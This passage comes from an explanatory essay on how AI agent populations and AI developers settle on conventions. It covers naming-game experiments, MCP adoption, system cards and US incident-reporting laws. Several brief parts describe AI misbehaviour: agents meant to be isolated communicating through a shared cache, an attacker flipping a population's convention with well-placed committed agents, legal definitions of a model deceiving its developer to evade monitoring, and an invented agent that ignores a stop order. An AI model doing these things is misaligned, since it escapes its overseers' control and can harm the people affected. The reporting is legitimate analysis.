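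The difference came mainly from agents that had failed twice. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while agents with the opposite history returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Both histories therefore favoured M. Later meetings magnified this small advantage because agents encountered M more often and succeeded with it more often. A developer who tested a single agent without a history would not detect the advantage.

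In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the bias changes with group size. Running thousands of language-model agents would have cost too much, so they recorded the probability that a model would choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings. They then simulated agents that followed these probabilities, again with copies of one model in each population.

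The word pairs came from a test for social stereotypes. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African". The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the probability that two separate groups would settle on the same word.

| Agents in the group | Settled on "African" | Two separate groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 72% | 60% |
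| 100 | 98% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide which convention a small group adopts, but in a large group the luck averages out and the model's slight tendencies decide the outcome. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse their members' preferences. Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

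This predictability could help two large populations of the same model, which might settle on the same convention without any contact, but it could make coordination harder between models from different developers. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations of Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Two firms could each run a population that reliably agrees on a convention and find that the two conventions conflict.

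### Who meets whom

In those experiments any agent could meet any other, but real agents usually deal with a limited set of partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks where only linked agents could meet. Each population simulated a single model, using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded.

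For three of the four models, populations took longer to agree when agents had fewer links. QwQ agents with four neighbours each needed up to 12 times as many rounds as in a population where everyone could meet, while those with 16 neighbours needed less than twice as many. The network occasionally changed which convention won, too. GPT-4o populations choosing between "he" and "she" nearly always settled on "she" when everyone could meet, but on the four-neighbour network "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

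Sparse networks are slow to reach agreement partly because neighbours who keep meeting can settle on a convention that conflicts with the rest of the population's. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before each meeting, populations usually agreed sooner, and the ten slowest cases took 45 per cent less time. Stable neighbours did help in one case, where large Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours but never did when everyone could meet.

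Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the effect of memory depends on the network. They ran 432 simulations of 16 agents, each with three neighbours, and varied whether agents remembered two, five or ten meetings. In networks that mixed the whole group well, pairs of agents with the shortest memory eventually matched 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent for those with the longest, because older memories kept outdated choices in use. In networks with tighter clusters, the figures were 94.2 and 89.1 per cent.

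Most meetings can succeed even when a population is split between two conventions. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 links between them. If two clusters settle on different letters and only two links join them, the other 22 links still connect agents that match, so about 92 per cent of meetings succeed. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's simulations, clustered networks kept more competing letters than the other networks. Agents that linked different clusters matched less often than the rest because they kept receiving conflicting evidence. A developer that monitors only the success rate of meetings could miss the split until agents from different clusters have to work together.

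### How a listener can prevent agreement

De Nobili and colleagues traced the differences between models to individual decisions. They used the original naming game, but with a small language model as the listener, answering yes or no when asked whether to add a name to its list. If the answer was yes, both agents dropped all their other names, whether or not the name had already been on the listener's list.

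Let π be the probability that the listener accepts a name already on its list, and φ the probability that it accepts one that isn't. In the standard game π is 1 and φ is 0. With two names, the lead now grows at the rate

(z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)(x − y).

An early lead grows only if 3π − 2φ > 1, where π is the probability that a listener recognises a familiar name and φ is the probability that it accepts an unfamiliar one. If a listener never accepts unfamiliar names, it must recognise more than a third of familiar ones for the lead to grow. If it accepts a quarter of unfamiliar names, it must recognise more than half of familiar ones.

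The researchers tested three models at different temperatures, again with one model per population. Mistral 7B behaved almost like the standard listener at every temperature. Llama 3.1 8B accepted more unfamiliar names as the temperature rose, and its populations took about four times as long to agree at the highest setting as at the lowest. Both results fit the formula.

Microsoft's Phi-3 14B did not fit the two-name formula. It recognised familiar names about 75 per cent of the time at the lowest temperature and 30 per cent at the highest, so its populations should have agreed sooner at the lowest. But 150 agents at the lowest temperature had still not agreed after 175,000 meetings, while those at the highest had. The low-temperature agents had each collected more than 30 names, and the formula leaves out the time needed to clear such long lists. The question put to the models was also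 ambiguous, because a listener that already has a name could sensibly refuse to add it again. De Nobili and colleagues accept that different wording could change the values of π and φ.

### Populations of mixed models

In all these experiments, each population consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't directly show whether agents from different developers would form a convention together. As an indirect check, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave two other models 240 histories from their Gemini simulations and asked what to choose next. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so 94 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

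The three models evidently respond to experience in much the same way, so a mixed group would probably reach agreement. But Flint and colleagues show that slight differences in how models respond can lead large populations towards opposite words. The convention a mixed population chose might therefore depend on how many agents each developer contributed and which agents met most often.

### Overturning a convention

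A committed minority can still overturn an established convention. Its members always make the same alternative choice, whatever their partners do, so they have the same effect as constant mistakes in one direction. In the stag hunt example, agents that always used the private log would displace the joint format once their choices made up more than a quarter of those that other agents saw.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with successes on one letter, then introduced agents committed to another. The share needed to convert the population ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. The letter that tended to win from a fresh start was also harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without committed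 agents. Passaro and colleagues cite a threshold of 25 per cent from an earlier experiment with people.

The position of the committed agents matters as well as their number. On a network of 10,000 agents in which a few had many more links than the rest, Passaro and colleagues found that the median share of committed agents needed to change the convention was 3 per cent when they occupied the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they occupied the least-connected positions. An attacker could therefore change a convention without breaking into any existing agent, by adding a small number of committed agents in well-connected positions. A developer could use the same method to replace a harmful convention.

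### Coordination through shared traces

Agents can learn from each other without meeting. Termites building a nest respond to the material that other termites have left, and biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy. Software agents can coordinate in a similar way when they share a file store.

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of store to four agents running on the same model. Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first had to find the digit sum of 659838, which is 39, and the second that of 861298, which is 34. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had unrelated arithmetic problems. The instructions described the store as a place for an agent's own intermediate results and never mentioned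 other agents.

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right product in 49 of 50 runs. When the researchers gave each agent a private store without changing the instructions, the number fell to 0 of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the test independently and got 47 and 0.

Most of the difference came from one clause in the instructions, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting an answer. Without it, the number of runs in which one Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the test. The agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but didn't look again after their partner had written something.

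Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash failed for a different reason. They seldom or never wrote down their intermediate results, so their partners had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, both models found and used them in nearly every run.

The agents also needed matching labels. The task called the two intermediate results C_A and C_B, so each agent could look for those names. When agents had to invent names, matching ones could cause errors. In the second researcher's version of the task, copies of GPT-5 nano often stored different results under the same name, such as "calc" or "temp", so they overwrote each other's entries and read back the wrong numbers.

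These traces did not create common knowledge, because the agents didn't know that anyone else could read the store. Developers may overlook such a channel for the same reason. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a shared software cache to communicate.

### When experience is too expensive

The naming game works because failures do little harm and agents can try again many times. In the example with four agents, five of the seven meetings failed. With ten letters and no initial preference, nine out of ten first meetings fail. That failure rate is acceptable when a mismatch means converting a file, but not when it disables a service. Some joint actions are also so rare that an agent might be replaced before it gains enough experience.

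When agents can refuse to act, two that start out too unsure of each other to risk moving to the backup will both stay where they are. Neither sees the other move, so they gain no evidence to make them more confident, however often the situation recurs.

Repeated encounters can also keep groups on different conventions. Suppose Alder's agents have settled on JSON and Birch's on XML, and each agent chooses whatever format most of its last five partners used. If one meeting in ten is with the other firm's agents, the probability that at least three of an agent's last five partners came from the other firm is less than 1 per cent. An agent that did switch would fail with its own group and soon switch back. Both conventions would survive, and nearly every meeting between the firms would fail. Firms can become locked into incompatible standards in a similar way, and they also face the cost of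 replacing what they have already built.

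## How rival developers settle on one standard

A developer that has built a report format into its products would like that format to become the standard, but it also gains from using the same format as its rivals, as in the battle of the sexes game in game theory.

Economists call the gain from sharing a standard a network effect. The usual example is the telephone, which is worth more to each owner when there are more people to call. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed such markets in 1985 and showed that customers choose a product partly based on how many others they expect to choose it, so a product can succeed because people expect it to. They also found that firms with many users or a strong reputation tend to resist making their products compatible with rivals', while smaller firms tend to want compatibility.

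### How many adopters it takes

Suppose that Alder publishes its report format for anyone to use. Every other firm has an in-house format, which is worth v to that firm because its software already fits it. The published format has no such advantage, but it brings a gain of g for each other firm that uses it. If n others use it, adopting is worth gn, so a firm switches when

n > v/g.

The table applies this rule to four firms, with g equal to 1.

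| Firm | Value of its own format | Other adopters it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cedar | 1.5 | 2 |
| Elm | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fir | 3.5 | 4 |

Once Alder uses the format, Birch has enough reason to adopt it. Once both use it, Cedar adopts it too, and so on until all five firms share the format and each gains 4. Economists call this a bandwagon. If Birch's own format were worth 1.5 instead of 0.5, no firm would switch, although all five would still be better off sharing. An observer might wrongly conclude that the firms had no use for a common format.

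Birch could break the deadlock by looking ahead. If it knew the other firms' values, it would see that Cedar, Elm and Fir would follow, so it would adopt the standard at a short-term loss. In *Network Markets and Consumer Coordination*, Ambrus and Argenziano (2004) assume that groups of consumers do coordinate whenever it is in their interest and they can do so without communicating. This assumption is harder to defend for firms that keep their costs secret.

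### Lock-in and delay

In 1989 W. Brian Arthur studied what happens when adopters arrive one at a time and each permanently choose one of two rival technologies. Suppose each new firm is equally likely to favour JSON or XML. A format's value to the firm rises by 3 if it is the firm's favourite and by 1 for each earlier adopter. A firm gives up its favourite only when the other format leads by more than three adopters. Once one format is four adopters ahead, every later firm chooses it and its lead can only grow.

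One format wins after 16 firms on average, and at the start either is equally likely to win. But if the first two firms both favour JSON, it wins 75 per cent of the time. Arthur called the result lock-in, and it can last even if the losing format becomes better. If 40 firms use JSON and an improvement makes XML worth 10 more to everyone, the next firm still gets at least 40 from JSON and at most 13 from XML.

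Firms that could all switch may also hesitate, as Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each earn 3 from an old format and would earn 5 if both moved to a new one, but a firm alone on either format earns 1. A firm that moves cannot go back, but the other sees the move before deciding. If Alder knows that Birch also prefers the new format, it moves and Birch follows. Farrell and Saloner proved that the same holds for any number of firms with identical preferences, provided they all know their preferences are identical.

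Now suppose Alder isn't sure what Birch wants. If r is the probability that Birch will follow, moving first is worth 5r + (1 − r), which is more than 3 only when r exceeds one half. If each firm thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will follow, neither moves, even though each would follow if the other moved first. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Talking solves the problem when both firms want to switch, but Farrell and Saloner found that it can slow an industry's switch when the firms disagree about the new standard.

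### Leading, negotiating or both

Firms that each want their own standard to win can wait for one of them to lead, or they can negotiate. Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared these two routes in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*. In their market version, each firm can commit irrevocably to a standard without consulting the others, and the firms coordinate if one commits first and the rest follow. In their committee version, the firms negotiate before anyone commits. They found that the committee is slower but more likely to reach agreement, and that it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but can also commit on their own, does better than the committee.

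An example simpler than their model gives the same ranking. It uses the earlier battle of the sexes, in which a match is worth 2 to the firm whose format wins and 1 to the other, and each round of delay shrinks these payoffs by 10 per cent. In the market, each firm either launches its own format or waits. If only one launches, the other follows, but if both launch, they are stuck with incompatible formats and earn nothing. In the committee, each firm either insists on its own format or gives way, and if both do the same, they meet again. In the hybrid, each firm can also launch its format between a failed meeting and the next one. The table shows the symmetric equilibrium of each game.

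| Route | Firms end up matching | Average rounds | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 63% | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| Committee | 100% | 6.1 | 0.99 |
| Hybrid | 68% | 1.3 | 1.00 |

The committee is slow because firms that fail to agree in one meeting can try again in the next. Each firm insists on its own format 91 per cent of the time, but would launch it in the market only 54 per cent of the time. The threat of a launch makes the hybrid process faster but risks a clash. The differences in value are small, and their size would change with different payoffs.

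A coin toss at the first meeting would give each firm 1.5 on average, so the committee wastes about a third of what the firms could have had. But delay can also help select a good standard, as Farrell and Simcoe (2009) point out in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. When firms cannot pay each other or find a real compromise, a consensus committee becomes a war of attrition, won by the side that can wait longer. Waiting favors the better proposal if the firms with better proposals hold out longer. An immediate random choice can be better or worse than waiting, depending on how much quality matters. Farrell and Simcoe found that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both, even if it knows nothing about the proposals' quality.

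In practice, the routes often overlap. Funk and Methe (2001), in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms*, describe how governments and firms shaped global mobile phone standards through both committees and markets. They argue that governments could influence how many users a system had and how many users people expected it to have. In the adoption example, either could be enough to start a bandwagon.

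### Rules that work without penalties

A government can also choose one standard for everyone. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argued that a law can coordinate people by serving as a focal point, in addition to the penalties that economists usually use to explain obedience. Suppose a country has no rule about which side of the road to use, and two approaching drivers are both worse off if they choose different sides. The government announces "Drivers stay on the left", and everyone knows it will never punish violations. Drivers may still keep left because each expects the others to, even if they don't respect the government or think left is better.

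Other messages can have the same effect, such as a department store sign that tells separated shoppers where to meet. In an experiment McAdams cites, pairs had three equally good ways to match, and a suggestion from the experimenters raised the rate of coordination from 40 to 98 per cent. In another experiment, with groups of four, letting a randomly chosen leader send suggestions raised the rate from 17.8 to 78.9 per cent.

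Why a suggestion helps is less obvious when there are only two options, because naming left also singles out right as the only side not named. McAdams explains this through psychology. If two people both watch a pointer stop on blue rather than red, most will expect each other to choose blue.

Law has two advantages over most other messages. It usually gets more publicity, which brings it closer to common knowledge, and it can be unique. If three systems of measurement each have many supporters, one more ordinary recommendation will change nothing, but the only law on the subject will stand out. McAdams adds that officials whose announcements people follow can gain a reputation for predicting behaviour, which makes people more likely to follow their next announcement.

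Uniqueness can also work against governments. McAdams notes that if several local governments endorse different systems and a single religious leader endorses one, the leader's message may become the focal point. Similarly, if developers sell in many countries and each country has its own rules for incident reports, a private specification may be the only one that stands out everywhere, as long as developers know that their rivals have seen it too.

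### Doubts about law as a focal point

McAdams acknowledged that the experiments supported his theory only indirectly because they did not test law itself. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, came closer to testing law by using a Hawk-Dove game. In this game, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. Messages that highlighted one outcome made it more common, even when players could see that a random device had chosen the message. Messages from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than the device's only if that person had won the role on merit. In a later paper, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, the two researchers called the theory exceedingly difficult to test in the field. One difficulty is that real laws usually bring penalties as well as publicity.

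The same rule can also work well in one place and badly in another. The legal scholar Mitu Gulati observes that countries around the world have similar stop and yield signs, but that drivers in his home town in India often don't seem to understand them. Nadler (2017) argues that law influences people mainly through the values and norms of the groups they belong to. If so, a government's choice of format might have little effect on engineers who follow the norms of other engineers.

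The theory is weakest where the same party always gets the worse outcome. Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, considers Hawk-Dove games with unequal payoffs, in which players cannot easily swap roles. She argues that people in such games tend to coordinate on features they already notice, such as sex or race, so they don't need the law to provide a focal point. Once the convention exists, those who would gain most from changing it also risk the most by standing firm, and an announcement without penalties does not reduce that risk. A small developer that follows a new official format while the market leader keeps its own faces much the same risk. Wax thinks law can still help by encouraging people who are morally outraged to accept the risk, but a firm's shareholders may not feel that outrage.

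Other critics accept the mechanism but think McAdams overstates its importance. Robert Ellickson's *Forceful Self-Help and Private Voice* (2017), a response to McAdams's later book, calls for more attention to when the state's voice is more salient than a private one, such as the pope's. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, concludes that coercion seems to dominate law, though he grants that a considerable part of law serves purposes such as coordination and providing information. Technical standards suit the theory because most firms want to use a standard once others have adopted it, without being forced. A private document can also coordinate firms on a standard, as a law can.

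### The Model Context Protocol

AI developers recently settled on one standard in this way, without a law requiring it. An AI assistant is more useful if it can reach the user's files, messages and databases, but developers used to build a separate connector for each combination of assistant and data source. Five assistants and 20 sources would need 100 connectors. If every assistant and source follows one protocol, each implements it once, and only 25 pieces of software are needed.

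Anthropic announced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. It published the specification for anyone to use, along with tools for developers. A program that offers data or functions through MCP is called a server, and an AI application that connects to it is called a client.

A new protocol of this kind has little to offer at first, because nobody wants to write servers before there are clients, or clients before there are servers. *Solving the Circular Conundrum*, a paper on this problem written with support from a Microsoft grant, discusses firms that attract early users with content and rewards. Anthropic supplied both clients and servers itself by adding MCP to its Claude desktop application and publishing ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. It also named Block and Apollo as early adopters and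 said four makers of programming tools were working with the protocol.

OpenAI followed four months later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 March 2025 that "people love MCP" and that OpenAI would support it across its products. Microsoft backed the protocol at about the same time, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was still asking in public whether to adopt it, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI And Microsoft Back MCP Standard For Web-Surfing AI Agents*. Google had decided to adopt the protocol by 10 April, when Tech Newsday published *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025). Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling MCP a good protocol that was "rapidly becoming an open standard".

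The order of events fits a bandwagon effect. Small firms with little to lose moved first, and their work made the protocol more valuable to larger ones. *OpenAI adopts Model Context Protocol to boost LLM tool integration* explains that adopting the protocol gave developers who used OpenAI's models access to a wide variety of existing tools and data sources. Katz and Shapiro's reasoning suggests that a firm with as many users as OpenAI might resist a rival's standard. But MCP connects an assistant to other companies' data and doesn't help users move from one assistant to another, so OpenAI may have felt it was giving up little.

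Up to this point coordination was largely tacit. Anthropic wrote and published the MCP specification, and its rivals decided one after another to use it. No committee had compared several candidates and chosen MCP. The firms could talk to each other, though, and may have done so privately. They could also watch each other's public announcements, which the agents in the earlier one-shot games could not do.

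### From imitation to negotiation

Formal cooperation followed within weeks. In *LLM digest*, Willison (2025) counted three major AI developers that added MCP support within eight days of each other in May. One was OpenAI, which let developers connect its models to MCP servers over the internet and joined the protocol's steering committee (OpenAI, *New tools and features in the Responses API*). During 2025 the protocol's maintainers, who decide on changes, also introduced formal governance with a process for community proposals.

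On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with Block and OpenAI. Its supporters included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. The new foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. A firm that relies on a competitor's protocol risks the competitor changing it to suit itself. Neutral ownership reduces that risk, and Anthropic said in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that the transfer was meant to keep MCP open and vendor-neutral.

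The firms now negotiate through the foundation's governing board, which decides on budgets, investments, new members and new projects, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. This resembles Farrell and Saloner's hybrid, except that the unilateral move came before the committee met. That order may have saved time, since the firms never had to argue about whose protocol to start from.

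By the time of the transfer, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits. The download figure doesn't measure the number of users, because automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly. Adoption by rivals is better evidence of a shared standard. *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025), published a day after the transfer, calls MCP a common standard and announces support for it across Google's services. OpenAI's developer documentation now includes an example that connects a GPT-6 model to an MCP server.

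MCP is easy to identify as a success in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how often published specifications catch on. Its spread also doesn't prove that it was the best available design. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes MCP's growth to its being open from the start, which let companies such as GitHub and Microsoft help build it. That is plausible, but many open specifications never gain users.

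### Other agent protocols

MCP mainly connects agents to tools and data, which left a need for other standards. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents to exchange messages and tasks, and presented it as a complement to MCP. Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM's similar Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A later that year. MCP and A2A overlap somewhat, since a developer can also use an MCP server to offer an agent to other agents as a tool.

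The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) began with two projects besides MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for where a software project should put its instructions to AI coding agents. Developers only have to agree on the name of a text file and roughly what belongs in it, which makes this one of the purest coordination problems in the field. Block contributed goose, an open-source agent rather than a protocol.

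Anthropic has since started on another standard, the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. Anthropic has opened a research preview of it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, whereas anyone could read and use MCP from the day it was announced. The limited preview gives Anthropic a chance to find faults before many firms depend on the design, but it also gives rival developers less to imitate.

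## Reporting formats and evaluation protocols

AI developers usually publish a system card with each major model, which describes the model and reports the tests they ran on it. They adopted this practice mostly by copying each other. They have had more trouble matching their incident reports and test methods, because a developer can read a rival's card but often can't see how the rival produced the numbers in it.

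### From model card to system card

The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted to let people compare models on fairness as well as the usual measures of performance, which would work only if many developers reported the same things. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections they suggested, including model details, training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Mitchell and colleagues also filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

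Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, then made the format easier to copy by publishing a guidebook and an online tool for writing cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, lists these aids along with school lessons on the subject. It found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so developers had some reason to write one regardless of what others did. But many cards were incomplete. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

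OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. The new name suited the document's wider scope, which included the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic switched from "model card" to "system card" in 2025, while Google kept the older name for its Gemini models. The two terms still get mixed up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a correction from "model card" to "system card", but another entry in the same list refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

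The table compares the card that OpenAI (2026) published for GPT-6 Astra with several that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for judging danger | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Tests of behaviour | A set of alignment evaluations | Alignment, honesty, safety as an agent, and users' wellbeing |
| Products in one card | Astra, with appendices on two other models and an agent product | One model, or two versions of a model with different safeguards |
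| Corrections after release | Dated list | Dated list |

OpenAI and Anthropic both test for dangerous capabilities, check whether the model behaves as intended (its alignment), and publicly correct their cards. But each judges danger by its own policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with the firm's Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. A reader can't convert one verdict into the other, so the two cards don't show which model is more dangerous.

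The cards also differ in length. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model stingy and contrasted it with the "giant doorstops" Anthropic publishes.

Legislators later built on developers' existing practice. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The report must give seven basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can comply by including this information in a system card or model card, and New York's law has the same clause.

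SB 53 therefore made part of an existing convention compulsory. It specifies which subjects a card must cover but lets developers choose their own tests, scales and layout. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the law requires public disclosures, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires similar disclosures to go directly to regulators.

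### When a developer has to report an incident

Incident reports have a less settled form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers had proposed reporting systems with different and even conflicting designs and goals.

The OECD sought a common format for reporting AI incidents before governments built systems that would be expensive to change. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 criteria from four existing resources, including a database of AI incidents and a website for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four, since these were the closest to an existing convention, and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material,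 the severity and the type of harm.

The table sets this voluntary framework beside three laws.

| | OECD | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, or a plausible risk of it | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
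| Fields | 29, of which 7 are mandatory | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | 4 | The same 4 |
| Deadline | None | "Without undue delay" for the most powerful general-purpose models; 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Recipient | Any body that adopts the framework | The EU's AI Office or national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
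| In force | Voluntary | August 2025 for general-purpose models; December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU column combines two duties, one for developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and one for providers of high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. The rules for high-risk systems have later dates because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

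In California and New York, each of the following is a critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
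3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

These triggers are much narrower than the OECD's in some respects. If an agent broke into another company's network and did $10 million of damage without injuring anyone, the OECD framework would class this as an incident because it harmed property. California and New York would probably require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. The developer would have to report such deception in both states even if it harmed nobody, while the OECD framework would class it as at most a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

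Even within California's law, "critical safety incident" has two meanings. The whistleblower section, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, also applies the term to general-purpose models below the frontier threshold and to thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage.

### How New York came to use California's text

New York's definitions match California's because its politicians negotiated over copying them. The legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced all of it. She and the bill's sponsor settled on a version that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions.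 Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

California's text had an obvious advantage as a meeting point, since it was already law and the largest developers had to follow it. New York differs on the deadline, among other points. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. Suppose Alder has good reason to suspect an incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 and confirms it on Friday. Its New York report is due at noon on Thursday, before it has confirmed the incident. Its California report is due on 16 March at the earliest.

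Alder can meet both deadlines by keeping to the shorter one. Developers can therefore adopt a single procedure even though the laws differ, and the strictest deadline becomes the practical standard. This wouldn't work if one state required something that another prohibited.

Illinois has a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the three states have created a "de facto national standard" for reporting safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* emphasises the differences, including Illinois's requirement for independent audits. California and New York do share a standard in their definitions, but a developer still has to deal with each state separately. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to California's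 reporting website, and New York has opened its own, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

State agencies in California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still want a copy of each report. A single federal form could therefore replace the two state forms without either legislature passing another law.

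### One incident in two formats

In an invented example, Alder's agent manages computers at a hospital in Canada. Birch's scheduling agent mistakenly tells it to free up capacity, so it switches off a set of patient alarms. Alder's staff order it to stop, but it carries on for 40 minutes until they disconnect it. Three patients are harmed. The table shows where each fact would go in the OECD framework and in the form that California and New York share.

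| Fact | OECD | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Optional field | Required field |
| The country | Optional field | No field |
| The number of people harmed | Optional field | No field |
| The part played by Birch's agent | Optional field | No field |
| How independently the agent was acting | Optional field | No field |
| What Alder did in response | Optional field | No field |
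| Why the event is legally reportable | No field | Required field |
| Whether Alder was using the model internally | No field | Required field |

The state form also requires a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Alder could put all the missing facts there, but it could also write two accurate sentences that never mention Birch. If Birch then filed its own report about the bad instruction and left out Alder, the state might count one event as two. To find incidents involving more than one AI system, an analyst could search the OECD reports for a completed field, but would have to read every state report and would find only the incidents where the developer had mentioned the other system.

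Developers can't easily arrive at a common format for incident reports by imitation, because they don't see each other's reports. California and New York both exempt these reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, combined information. California's annual summaries start on 1 January 2027, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, and New York's start a year later. System cards could spread because any firm could read a rival's card and borrow its headings, but somebody with authority over the incident report form has to choose its fields.

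### What makes two scores comparable

AI developers announce their models' test scores, but two firms can report scores on the same test and still have measured different things.

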